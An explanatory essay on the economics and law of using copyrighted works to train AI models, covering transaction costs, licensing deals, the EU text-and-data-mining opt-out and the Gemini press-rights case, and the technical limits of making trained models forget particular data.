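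With damages, the developer trains without asking, owes $2 million and keeps the other $8 million. But each owner would now have to spend the $50 to discover the copying, prove it and claim, which isn't worth doing to collect $2. Unless someone claims for all the owners at once, as the authors' lawyers did in the Anthropic books case, the liability rule in effect lets the developer use the works for free.

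Getting permission from everyone would mean licensing both books and forum posts, and the cost of paperwork matters much more for the posts. The publisher HarperCollins licensed books for AI training at $5,000 a title, according to *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026), so $50 of paperwork per title would be a small expense. The same $50 would make it impractical to license a forum post worth a fraction of a cent.

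The $50 could also fall if AI agents negotiated on behalf of creators and users, as Jurcys and Fenwick propose. If an agent could close a deal for $1, the developer could license all million works and leave $7 on each to share. Jurcys and Fenwick warn that agents might also collude or fail to coordinate. A harder problem is that agents can negotiate quickly and still not know who owns each work. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that buyers cannot tell by inspecting data whether the seller has the right to sell it, and that letting them inspect it may give them a free copy.

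### Owners who hold out

Even when negotiating costs nothing, a deal can fail because of holdout, in which people whose permission is essential ask for too much. Suppose a recording is worth $100 to a developer, and the composer, lyricist, publisher, singer and record label can each refuse permission. Each would accept $10, but each knows the deal needs their permission and asks for $30. The total comes to $150, so the developer doesn't license the recording.

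The American legal scholar Michael Heller described an extreme case in a 1998 article, *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*. In Moscow after communism, he saw empty shops behind street kiosks full of goods. Different bodies held the rights to sell, lease, occupy and take income from the same shop, and any of them could block its use. In an anticommons like this, a resource goes unused because too many people can keep others out, whereas a commons is overused because too many people can use it and nobody can keep others out.

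The Moscow shops are an imperfect comparison for training data. A shopkeeper needed every permission for one particular shop, but a developer rarely needs any particular work. If one owner in the million demands $1,000, the developer drops her work and loses $10. Holdout is a serious threat only when the developer cannot easily do without the owner's works, or when it has already trained the model and would have to pay heavily to remove them.

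In scientific publishing, a few large companies hold most of the rights, which weakens developers in negotiations, according to *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models*. Developers can easily find these owners, but the owners can charge more because there are few of them. This is ordinary market power, and a developer can still get a licence if it pays.

Anticommons warnings have also been wrong before. Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg argued in 1998 that overlapping patents could choke biomedical research. But when John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen surveyed academic researchers in 2005, almost none had abandoned a project because of someone else's patent, and few had checked for patents. AI developers also mostly went ahead without checking for rights, but owners of the works they used sued them.

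### Courts have transaction costs too

In *Property Rules and Liability Rules: The Cathedral in Another Light* (1995), James Krier and Stewart Schwab argued against the rule of thumb, concluding that high transaction costs alone do not justify a liability rule. They objected that whatever makes bargaining expensive often makes valuation expensive too, whereas the usual argument assumes that a court can set damages cheaply and correctly. If there are a million owners, the judge has a million losses to assess. If bargaining fails because each side hides what the work is worth to it, the judge has to rely on evidence from the same two sides.

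Their objection applies well to training data. The International Center for Law & Economics, which is sceptical of compulsory consent, told regulators that it may be impossible to value a single input at the training stage. A judge setting damages would have as much trouble with this as a negotiator setting a licence fee.

A court can save money by awarding every owner an average amount, but this underpays owners with unusually large losses. American statutory damages work somewhat like this, but the amounts have little to do with the value of the works. At the minimum of $750 per work, a developer would owe $750 million for using a million eligible works, when the use is worth $10 million. No developer would choose to train on those terms, so statutory damages would work as a ban, even though they look like a liability rule.

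Krier and Schwab rejected the presumption that damages are better when bargaining is expensive, but they did not show that requiring consent costs less. I don't think the costs are equal for AI training. A consent rule makes the developer look for every owner, while under a damages rule a court values only the works that somebody sues over. For works of small value, damages probably cost less in total, but much of the saving comes from owners who never claim compensation.

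### Bargaining around a court's price

In *Solomonic Bargaining* (1995), Ian Ayres and Eric Talley defended liability rules even between two parties who can easily talk, the case where the rule of thumb recommends them least. They worried that the parties would lie. A newspaper with a veto overstates its loss to get a better price, the developer understates its gain, and some worthwhile deals fail.

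Suppose the newspaper's loss and the developer's gain are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and each side knows only its own figure. If every worthwhile deal went through, the average net gain would be 16.7. A theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite implies that when the newspaper has a veto, even the best bargaining procedure reaches only 14.1. If the developer could instead train without permission by paying 50, the newspaper's average loss, it would do so whenever its gain was above 50, and the average net gain would be 12.5 before any negotiation.

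The parties can then bargain around the 50, and Ayres and Talley argued that they would bargain more honestly. A newspaper that would lose 80 wants to pay the developer not to use its work. One that would lose 20 wants to offer a discount to developers who would not pay 50. If the second newspaper pretends to have a large loss, it seems to want to buy protection rather than sell licences, so exaggerating no longer reliably gets it a better deal.

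Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell replied in the same year that this advantage in bargaining did not always hold. They thought liability rules did well mainly because the taker uses its own knowledge of its gain when it decides whether to pay. The result also depends on the court's figure being right on average. If the court had set the price at 20, the average net gain without bargaining would fall from 12.5 to 8. Newspapers would also dislike having to pay developers to leave their archives alone. The bargaining argument is still a useful warning that a veto can block deals between two large companies, but it does not apply to a million people who will never negotiate.

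### Owners who build their own licences

Robert Merges gave the most developed defence of strong rights in *Contracting into Liability Rules* (1996). He agreed that bargaining individually over many works is hopeless, but denied that the state therefore has to set the price. Owners who can refuse permission and who deal repeatedly with the same users have a reason to set up an organisation that grants licences on behalf of all the owners.

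Merges's main example was music. American songwriters could not negotiate with every restaurant and dance hall, so in 1914 some of them founded ASCAP, a society that sells one licence to its whole catalogue and shares out the fees by formula. Members give up the power to refuse individual users, who pay a standard price, so the members have in effect adopted a liability rule by contract. Merges thought this better than a price set by Congress, because people who know the trade set the rates and can change them, while a statutory rate tends to stay at whatever level political bargaining produced.

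Suppose each owner in the example spends the $50 once, to join a society that then licenses every developer at negligible extra cost. Each developer that trains on a work creates a net gain of $8, so the gains from seven developers are enough to cover the cost of joining.

Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, say that collective management societies are "uniquely equipped" to help rights owners earn money from AI. The Copyright Clearance Center, which sells collective licences, published the paper.

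The government has had a larger role in the music precedent than Merges's argument suggests. ASCAP has operated under an antitrust settlement with the US government since 1941, and a federal judge can set its fees when it and a user cannot agree. Publishers who negotiated jointly with AI developers might face similar antitrust complaints. Songwriters were also a fairly small profession with a common interest, whereas people who write product reviews and forum posts have no society and little reason to form one. If a developer paid $250 million a year and 100 million people shared it equally, each would get $2.50, minus the cost of sending the money.

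Sag, an American copyright scholar, argues that private and collective payment schemes cannot work at the scale of the internet. I find this convincing for the open web but much less so for books, music and news.

### The licences signed so far

Developers and owners have signed many licences since 2023. In April 2026, Jurcys and Fenwick put the total at about 280, though the page they cite for it dates from February 2025. These are some of the larger or better-documented deals.

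| Owner and developer | Date | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press and OpenAI | July 2023 | Part of the news archive, price undisclosed |
| Shutterstock (image library) and OpenAI | July 2023 | Six years of access to images, video and music |
| Reddit and Google | February 2024 | $60 million a year |
| News Corp and OpenAI | May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years |
| Dotdash Meredith (magazines) and OpenAI | May 2024 | $16 million a year |
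| HarperCollins and a technology company | November 2024 | $5,000 a book, half to the author |
| Gannett and Perplexity | July 2025 | *USA Today* and over 200 local titles |
| Warner Music with Udio and with Suno | November 2025 | Licences that settled lawsuits |

OpenAI pays News Corp partly in credits for OpenAI services, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. Shutterstock said it earned $104 million from AI licensing in 2023, and it pays photographers a share through a fund. Smaller sellers are paid by the unit. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found prices of €0.30 to €2 for an independent music track and $1 to $4 for a minute of video.

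These prices suggest that some developers could afford to license books. At HarperCollins's rate, the 482,460 books in the Anthropic settlement would have cost $2.4 billion, which a leading developer could pay. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for pirating them. The comparison is rough, because HarperCollins offered selected titles and other owners might have wanted more or refused.

Music is an even clearer example of owners being easy to find, because three companies control most commercially successful recordings. Jurcys and Fenwick cite an early investor in Suno who said he probably would not have invested if it had signed deals with the labels at the start, because "they needed to make this product without constraints". Suno later got a licence from Warner after being sued.

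Licensing money mostly goes to organisations that already hold large collections. Of 24 major deals examined by Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, only seven paid the people who made the material. The other 17 paid intermediaries and left out, for example, Reddit's users and the researchers who write for the academic publisher Wiley. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas say this is because individuals have too little material to meet the smallest purchase an AI company will make. One exception is *Le Monde*, whose journalists get 25% of the revenue because their union bargained for it.

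The case for injunctions as a way of helping creators is weaker when a company owns the rights. If News Corp can block AI developers from using its articles, it collects the fees for allowing that use, and its journalists' contracts determine whether they get a share. Damages would also go to News Corp.

Small developers also miss out on the best data. ProMarket's *Content licensing agreements will concentrate markets without standardized access* (2025) argues that only a few large AI companies can buy it, and calls for a statutory or collective licence with standard terms. Another ProMarket essay notes that leading language models train on trillions of tokens (fragments of text) taken from the public web, and concludes that "Licensing does not scale". Both seem right, the first about the best data and the second about the web as a whole. The signed deals cover big, well-kept archives, so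 they are almost no evidence that developers could license the rest of the web.

Market prices are also hard to infer from the deals. Developers signed them while courts were still deciding whether training needs permission, so they may have been paying partly for fresh or well-organised material and partly to avoid a lawsuit.

### Could one licence cover everyone?

Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, treated collective licensing as a possible compromise between developers and owners in her keynote talk *Generative AI* (2025). Her 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* examines its feasibility in detail. According to *At the boundary*, the editorial by Ho, Nyarko and colleagues (2026) that introduces the paper, she thinks large publishers may well negotiate licences, but transaction costs for individual authors are too high for collective licensing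 to be feasible without some intervention. She also discusses payments fixed by statute and levies on commercial AI products, and finds difficult economic and practical problems with both.

Merges expected strong rights to produce collective licences, but Samuelson expects that, for individual authors, they will not do so unaided. The evidence so far is mixed. In *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI*, Stephens answered earlier scepticism from Samuelson by pointing to a licence from the Copyright Clearance Center, but conceded that it lets companies use works inside their own AI systems and does not cover training. The Swedish music society STIM and Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency have worked on voluntary AI licences, though these remain rare in the European Union, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*. Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground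 in the Tug of War* describes Real Simple Licensing, started by web publishers and a creator of the RSS news-feed format. It lets a website state its terms in a form software can read and adds a body to negotiate and collect royalties, but developers still have to agree to pay.

The US Copyright Office took a position close to Merges's in its May 2025 report. It recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention, and considering targeted measures only if the market failed for particular kinds of work. Patently-O's *Copyright Thicket and President Trump's AI Training Data Solution* (2025) reports that the Office declined to endorse compulsory licensing without evidence of such a failure. A European Parliament study, *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025), instead favoured a statutory licence, warning that relying on licensing markets alone risked high clearance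 costs.

The Copyright Office's wait-and-see approach seems sensible for publishers and record companies, who are signing deals. But licensing is already visibly failing for individual authors, and it isn't clear what further evidence would change the Office's position. The approach also assumes that developers need licences. If American courts hold that most training is fair use, the licensing market may shrink to data that developers cannot get by scraping.

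The Nordic countries have long used extended collective licensing. A society that represents many owners of a kind of work signs a licence, and the law extends it to owners who never joined, unless they opt out. An AI developer with such a licence doesn't have to find a million people before training, though the society still has to find them to pay them.

### Europe's change of default

European Union law addresses transaction costs by letting developers copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining unless the owner objects. Ordinary copyright requires them to get the owner's permission first. The exception is in Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive and came up in GEMA's case against OpenAI. The later AI Act confirms that copying for AI training needs permission unless an exception like this applies (Senftleben, 2025, *Win-Win*).

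In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the developer starts with the entitlement, and the owner can take it back without paying the developer by giving notice. After that, a property rule protects her. If reserving rights costs an owner $5 of trouble, the results in the example are efficient for both kinds of owner. Owners who would lose $2 stay silent, so the developer trains on their work and nobody spends $50. An owner who would lose $30 opts out, and the developer does without her work, which is worth $10 to it.

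But owners who don't opt out get nothing, because the European rule lets AI companies use their work for free, whereas a liability rule would require payment. Together these owners are $2 million worse off, and most of them would not know they had a choice. In 2024, Frank Pasquale and Haochen Sun proposed combining an opt-out with a levy on AI companies to compensate owners. Sag thinks this scheme, among others, is unworkable.

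The opt-out also fits badly with extended collective licensing. If an owner has not opted out of the exception, training on her work is already lawful and needs no licence. A collective licence could therefore cover only owners who had opted out, and they would have to opt out again to avoid the licence, as Wolters Kluwer points out.

### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

The EU's highest court has not yet decided whether Article 4 covers training generative AI. Its first case on the technology began when Like Company, a Hungarian web publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, describes the company's main example, an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When asked to summarise it, Gemini gave the dimensions of a dolphin pool that the article never mentioned. Like Company relied on the separate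 right that EU law gives press publishers over online use of their articles, not on copyright.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose role is to advise the court before it rules, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. He advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and training is not an "online use" of a press article. For completeness, he added that the mining exception generally allows developers to train on protected works, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026).

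He also found that this reading satisfies the international rule that copyright exceptions must be limited to special cases, must not conflict with normal exploitation of a work and must not unreasonably harm its owner. According to Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, he reached this conclusion even though he accepted that a market for training licences exists and that free training would reduce its revenue. He reasoned in part that licensing work by work would carry considerable transaction costs.

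The opinion is weak authority for now. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. The opinion does not bind the judges, who had only begun to deliberate when he delivered it. Judgments usually come several months after an opinion, which would put this one in 2027, and the judges may follow his advice to say nothing about training.

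Szpunar thought that Google could infringe through Gemini's answers if the chatbot got round a paywall or a block on bots, or if an answer followed an article's wording so closely that readers no longer needed the original. He believed this left publishers in a "strong bargaining position", since chatbots need news. Thibault Schrepel, a competition lawyer, disagrees. He points to Szpunar's own observation that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may lose its place in search results, while Google can replace one publisher with another. Schrepel counted 34 claims about the market in the opinion and found no source for 18.

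Since 2023, Google has let websites opt out of Gemini training alone through a separate instruction, which Google says does not affect search rankings. But Google still loses very little when a small publisher opts out.

### What happens to an opt-out

Websites usually opt out with a file called robots.txt, which lists the bots they do not want and the pages those bots should leave alone. Courts disagree about what counts as a valid reservation of rights. In October 2024 an Amsterdam court held that publishers who had blocked only "big AI bots" had not reserved their rights against a smaller company's bot, according to Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training*. A Danish court, however, accepted a notice on an ordinary web page, with no robots.txt entry, as Wolters Kluwer's *EU copyright law roundup* reports. In the LAION case, the Hamburg appeals court found that a photo agency's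 plain-language terms were not machine-readable by the standards of 2021.

Biga (2026) supports the opt-out in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, but says it needs standard, machine-readable signals to work. The European Parliament wants the EU's intellectual property office to manage opt-outs centrally. That would help because robots.txt protects websites rather than individual works. A photographer can block bots on her own site but not on other sites that have reposted her pictures, and a novelist can't edit the robots.txt file of a pirate site that hosts her book.

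Many large sites do use the signals. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that, within about a year, robots.txt restrictions had closed off more than a quarter of the most important and actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used training dataset. But compliance is voluntary. TollBit, which profits from this problem by selling publishers tools for charging AI bots, found that about 13% of AI bot requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% at the end of 2024. Many of those requests fetched pages to answer users' questions, not to train models. Site owners can see in their logs that a bot ignored robots.txt, but not what the developer did with the copy.

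Jurcys and Fenwick report the criticism that opt-outs do little for individual owners. Opt-outs also come too late for many works, because developers had collected much of the web before most owners had heard of AI training. An opt-out made today keeps a work out of future collections but does not remove it from existing datasets or finished models.

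## Can a trained model be made to forget particular data?

Deleting a newspaper's articles from a stored dataset is easy, but removing them from a model that has already trained on them is much harder. For today's large language models, the only method guaranteed to work is to train a new model without the articles. Methods that need less computation can stop a model from reciting a text, but researchers have often recovered material that these methods seemed to have removed.

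### Why there is nothing to delete

Training adjusts a model's weights in steps, and each step starts where the last one ended. Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each example. If the examples are 4, 8 and 2, the weight goes to 2, then 5, then 3.5. Without the 4, it would go to 4, then 3. The 4 initially moved the weight by 2 but accounts for only 0.5 of the final value, because the later examples partly overwrote its effect. Subtracting the original 2 to remove the 4 would therefore give 1.5 instead of the correct 3.

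The right correction is easy to work out for a model with one weight, but a real model has billions, and nobody has a practical way to calculate what one example contributed to each of them. Training is also partly random, as Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues pointed out in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). The software shuffles the examples, and processors working in parallel finish in a different order each time, so two runs on the same data end with different weights.

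Bogen, Cooper and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that no one can find and erase a particular training example in a model's weights. A company can do this with a database record because each record has a location.

### Retraining only part of the system

Training repeatedly on the same dataset produces slightly different models, so researchers define exact unlearning by probabilities. Unlearning is exact if training with an article and then removing it produces each possible model with the same probability as training without the article. An owner cannot check this by looking at the weights, since training with or without the article could have produced them. Bourtoule and colleagues treat the procedure itself as the evidence, because it guarantees exact unlearning if the developer follows it correctly.

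Retraining from scratch meets the definition. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper method that also meets it, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training):

1. The developer splits the data into shards and puts each article in only one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, with no exchange of information between the models.
3. It feeds each model its shard in slices, and saves a copy of the weights before adding each new slice.
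4. To answer a question, it asks every model and combines the answers, for instance by majority vote.

When an owner withdraws an article, the developer finds the shard and slice that held it, then retrains only that shard's model without the article, starting from the copy saved before training on that slice.

Suppose a developer splits 1,000 articles into 10 shards of 100 and trains a separate model on each shard. It divides each shard into four slices of 25 and trains the model on one slice, then two, then three, then all four, saving the model after each stage. This takes 25 + 50 + 75 + 100 = 250 article readings per model, or 2,500 for all ten. If a withdrawn article was in the last slice, the developer repeats only the final stage, about 100 readings. If it was in the first slice, the developer repeats all 250. The average across the four slices is about 188, so removing an article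 is roughly 13 times faster than retraining all ten models.

Sharding saves less retraining when many owners withdraw their works at once. Thirty withdrawals spread at random over ten shards would leave, on average, less than one shard untouched. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops helping at about three requests per shard, though slicing still saves some time. Removing the 482,460 books in the Anthropic settlement would have affected every shard in any plausible design. A developer could reduce the retraining by keeping each owner's works together. Bourtoule and colleagues tested a version that groups data by how likely people are to withdraw it.

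The measured savings were much smaller than the best case. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, unlearning was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on shopping records and 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder test with 1,000 kinds of object, unlearning was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by more than 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the data used to train that earlier model.

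According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the guarantee also doesn't cover people who choose what to withdraw in reaction to the model. A publisher that asks for removal because a chatbot recited its articles would therefore not be covered. The proposed repair is to assign data to the shards independently of one another.

Developers do not build large language models this way. A language model gets much of its ability from training one network on an enormous amount of text, so splitting the text among 20 networks would weaken each of them, as happened on ImageNet. The developer would have to run all 20 for every word of an answer. It would also have to store 1,000 saved copies, each about 810 gigabytes for a model the size of Meta's Llama 3 405B at two bytes per weight. And it must choose sharding before training starts because, as Bogen and colleagues note, nobody can convert a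 model like Llama 3 405B afterwards.

### Adjusting a finished model

Most research on unlearning in language models therefore concerns approximate unlearning, which changes the finished model. The developer needs a copy of the unwanted material (the forget set) and usually some material the model should keep (the retain set).

The most direct method is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the data to be forgotten. Because the loss has no upper limit, this can continue until the model produces gibberish, so developers often mix in ordinary training on the data the model should retain.

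Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adapts a technique that developers use to make chatbots favour one answer over another. It treats the forget set as rejected answers. Let r be the probability that the current model assigns to a passage, divided by the probability that the original model assigned to it. NPO minimises the average of (2/β) log(1 + r^β) over the forget set, where β is a constant, often 0.1. At the start r is 1, and NPO pushes the passage's probability down as hard as gradient ascent does. With β at 0.1, the push falls to 18% of its initial strength once the passage is ten billion times less likely than before. A 100-word passage reaches that point if each word becomes about a fifth less likely. Because the push weakens, the model tends to deteriorate more slowly than under gradient ascent.

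Other methods change a model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers it produces from text at each layer. RMU, one of the best known, trains the model so that these numbers turn into noise when it processes unwanted text and stay close to their old values otherwise. Related techniques try to identify the layers or neurons most involved with the unwanted data and change only those.

A developer can also try to subtract what a model learned from the unwanted text. The developer overtrains a copy of the model on that text, then moves the original's weights in the opposite direction from the changes that training made. A variant called Who's Harry Potter can leave the original's weights unchanged and apply the subtraction to its predictions each time it generates a word.

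All of these cost very little computation compared with retraining.

### Testing on invented authors and Harry Potter

The best test of unlearning is to compare the model with one that was never trained on the data. Researchers make this practical by taking a small existing model and training it on the material in a short final phase. They can then produce a second version without the material.

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, so that no model could have seen them before. They trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on this material, then tried to make each forget 2, 10 or 20 of the fictional authors. For every question, they compared the probability of a correct answer with that of several false ones. They then used a statistical test to check whether the pattern differed from that of a model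 never trained on those authors. They called the test's p-value forget quality. A value near 1 means the test found no difference between the two models, and a value below 0.05 means it found a clear one.

None of the four methods tested worked. When Llama-2-7B had to forget only two invented authors, forget quality never rose above 0.01. With more authors to forget, some methods scored higher but ruined the model, which sometimes produced gibberish after two passes through the data. Related knowledge also suffered. In one run with ten authors to forget, the model got much worse on the other invented authors and somewhat worse on real ones, while its general knowledge barely changed. Removing one newspaper's articles might therefore do most harm to a model's knowledge of other news.

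Scores rose quickly after that. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99, close to the maximum, on the two-author task. But that task has only 40 questions, and a statistical test on so few can easily miss a real difference. The method also leaves the original model's weights unchanged. It trains a small helper model on the unwanted facts and subtracts that model's predictions from the original's. If a court objected to a copy inside the model, as the Munich court did with OpenAI, this method would not remove it.

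*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested forgetting on real texts, the Harry Potter books and BBC news articles, using models with seven billion weights. The results on the books show how much else the models lost along with the unwanted text. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure overlap with the true wording, so even a model that never saw the books scores above zero.

| Model | Recites the books (lower is better) | Answers questions on the books (lower is better) | Answers questions on a fan wiki it should remember (higher is better) |
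|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Never trained on the books | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO, held close to the original on the wiki | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| Subtraction from the weights | 99.7 | 52.4 | 64.7 |
| Subtraction from the predictions (Who's Harry Potter) | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

Gradient ascent and plain negative preference optimization (NPO) erased the books by making the model unusable. NPO with a safeguard came close to the right result on the books, but the model's wiki score fell by a third. Subtracting from the model's weights had almost no effect.

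*Who's Harry Potter* is the most interesting result for copyright, which protects an author's wording but not the facts of a story. Its method almost eliminated the recitation, while the model kept most of its information about the books and the wiki. That is a fairly good outcome if the only aim is to stop copies from reaching users. But the developer still has the original weights, and now also has a second model that it trained even more heavily on Harry Potter.

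Lee and colleagues also checked whether an outsider could tell that the removed text had been in the training data. Almost every method left detectable traces. Some left the model giving the text a suspiciously high probability, and others a probability so low that the text stood out. Only gradient ascent came close to passing the test, on the news articles, where it had made the model useless. Such traces are a serious problem for a patient whose record was used to train a medical model. A publisher might not mind them, and could even use them to help prove that a developer had used its work.

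The models lost more of their remaining knowledge as the forget set grew from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and also when requests arrived one after another. Even 3.3 million tokens is probably only a few thousand news articles, whereas the New York Times accuses OpenAI of copying millions. Both benchmarks are also easier than real life because the researchers knew exactly where the unwanted knowledge came from, since they had just added it to the models.

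### Newer methods and the return of removed material

*OpenUnlearning* (2025) compared nine unlearning methods on three benchmarks and found that the strongest were RMU and SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO. The rankings were sensitive to how the methods were tested, though, so a developer could probably find a test on which its preferred method looked good. The paper also covered 16 ways of scoring success. Two of the most reliable measure how much of a text a tester must supply before the model completes the rest, and how much of the text the model predicts exactly.

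*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) extends this work to models that handle both images and text. Its tests of ten methods showed trade-offs between forgetting, general ability and resistance to attempts at recovery. It also examines whether the usual scores can distinguish real removal from superficial suppression, the question an owner or judge would most want answered.

*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that standard measures overstate how much a model has forgotten. A model may pass a test on the original book and still reproduce material derived from it, such as fan fiction. Rephrased or indirect questions can also bring back text that a direct question no longer produces. Maini and colleagues cite earlier work in which sensitive information remained in the weights after editing, and in which facts about Harry Potter survived an attempt to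 remove them. Lee and colleagues add that removed knowledge can resurface when a user's prompt supplies related material.

A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for such attempts and respond to them. It has no such control over a downloaded model, because users can alter the weights and test them for as long as they like.

### Removing information and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues argue that people use "unlearning" for two goals. Removal means that particular data had no influence on the weights. Suppression means that the model, or the product built around it, does not produce certain content. Most methods for language models, including the ones in the Harry Potter tests, aim at suppression even when their names suggest removal.

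Stopping a model from outputting information does not remove that information, which may still be in the weights. A model can also output information that was removed from its training data. A developer could delete every record of someone's phone number and retrain, and the new model might still generate the number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. If a user typed in a person's age and address, the model could also infer that person's illness from what it learned about similar people.

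Suppressing material often requires the developer to keep it. A filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man has to recognise him, so somebody must train it on pictures of him. A filter for a newspaper's articles would probably need a copy of the articles to compare with the model's answers. Filters also cannot distinguish an infringing picture from a parody, because the difference depends on how people use the picture.

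The distinction would change what a developer must do under a court order. In the Munich case, a filter could keep the nine songs out of ChatGPT's answers, but it would leave them in OpenAI's models, which the injunction also covers. Whether a court should accept a filter or an approximate method as compliance is a separate legal question. Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever achieve full legal compliance, and advise judges and policymakers to ask for reasonable efforts instead of perfect results.

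### Other copies of the same work

Even perfect retraining removes only the files that someone listed. Bogen and colleagues illustrate this with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its dataset had no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it included people's own photographs from places like Disney World, and the model still drew something very like him when asked for Mickey Mouse.

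The Harry Potter test shows the same effect with text. The comparison model was trained on the fan wiki but not on the books, and it scored 28.9 on questions about the books, about half the score of the model trained on them. Some of that score comes from chance overlap of words, but the wiki probably accounts for a good part of it.

News articles, like song lyrics, spread across the web. If the Times had its own files removed, the model would still have learned from quotations and reposted copies. A developer can search for exact duplicates, but short quotations, translations and summaries are harder to find, and the people who wrote them often had the right to do so. Images are even harder to trace. *Erase Persona, Forget Lore* (2026) is a benchmark for models that take in both pictures and text. It starts from the fact that one character may appear as a cartoon, a 3D model or a print on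 a T-shirt, so removing a single picture achieves little.

A broader search removes too much. Bogen and colleagues suggest that to stop a model from drawing anything close to Mickey Mouse, a developer might have to remove other cartoon mice as well. The case for removing only the owner's own files is fairly strong, since other people's summaries and lawful quotations do not belong to the owner. But the model would then probably still answer questions about the work.

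Other models may also contain the information. Developers sometimes train on the output of a competitor's model, and Anthropic has said that the Chinese company MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. If a court made Anthropic retrain Claude without a certain book, MiniMax's models would still contain anything they had learned from the book through those exchanges.

These other copies also limit what retraining can prove in court. A developer might retrain without a novelist's book and find that the new model still writes similar passages. Bogen and colleagues reject this as proof that the book was not the cause, because copies and imitations of it may remain in the data. They are also wary of a novelist relying on a single retraining run in which the passages disappeared, because two runs on identical data can give noticeably different outputs.

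### Models with removable parts

A developer can make data much easier to remove later by planning for removal in advance. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a language model with a separate module for each data owner. The model is a mixture of experts, a common design in which a router picks which of several sub-networks (the experts) handle each piece of text.

The developer trains an ordinary model on public data. Each data owner takes a copy, adds a new expert and trains only that expert on its own data. The owner can do this on its own machines without handing over the data. The developer then combines the experts into one model. If an owner withdraws, the developer deletes that owner's expert without retraining the model, and nothing from the owner's dataset remains.

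Shi and colleagues tested a version of FlexOlmo trained on public web text, maths, educational text and code. Across 24 tasks, it scored an average of 47.8, compared with 36.9 for a model trained on public data alone. A conventional model with unrestricted access to the data scored 46.3 with the same computation, which was enough to cover only half the data. With twice the computation, it covered all the data and scored 51.5. The design that allows data to be removed therefore scored about four points below the best alternative, but no lower than the conventional model given the same computation.

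With three experts active, FlexOlmo needed 2.5 times as much computation per answer as an ordinary model with seven billion weights. In a larger version with seven owners' collections, removing the news module made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on other tasks.

The guarantee covers only the data in the module, so a newspaper's article that had slipped into the public data would stay. Shi and colleagues removed news from the public data with an automatic classifier, which must have missed some. The score of 47.8 also includes an optional tuning step that uses each owner's data to choose public examples for training the router. After an owner leaves, the router might keep a faint trace of that choice. Without the step, FlexOlmo scored 46.7, which seems the fairer figure for an owner who wants complete removal.

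Each module has about four billion weights, and Shi and colleagues trained each on 50 billion tokens, so this design suits large archives. A million bloggers could not each have a module, but a collecting society could perhaps have one for all its members. If a member left, the developer would retrain only that module.

Shi and colleagues tested a fairly small model, and the design may not carry over easily to every stage of training. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) applies a similar approach to post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Freezing the shared layers did not work there, so the researchers let each module's training change them and averaged the resulting versions. Deleting a module would then leave some of its influence in the shared layers.

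*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests another approach, which could help with stray copies. The training software directs updates from unwanted material into a reserved set of weights, which the developer later disables. In a test on biology articles where some of the labels were wrong, this removed more biology knowledge than filtering the articles out beforehand, for the same loss of other abilities. Unlabelled biology articles still mostly changed the reserved weights. However, the test covered a whole subject, and one newspaper's reporting may be much harder to separate from everyone else's.

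### What full retraining costs

For most existing models, the only way to guarantee that particular data is removed is to retrain without it. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses data from the research group Epoch AI to chart the record cost of a training run. That record has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars by July 2026. These estimates cover chips and electricity for the final run and are quite uncertain.

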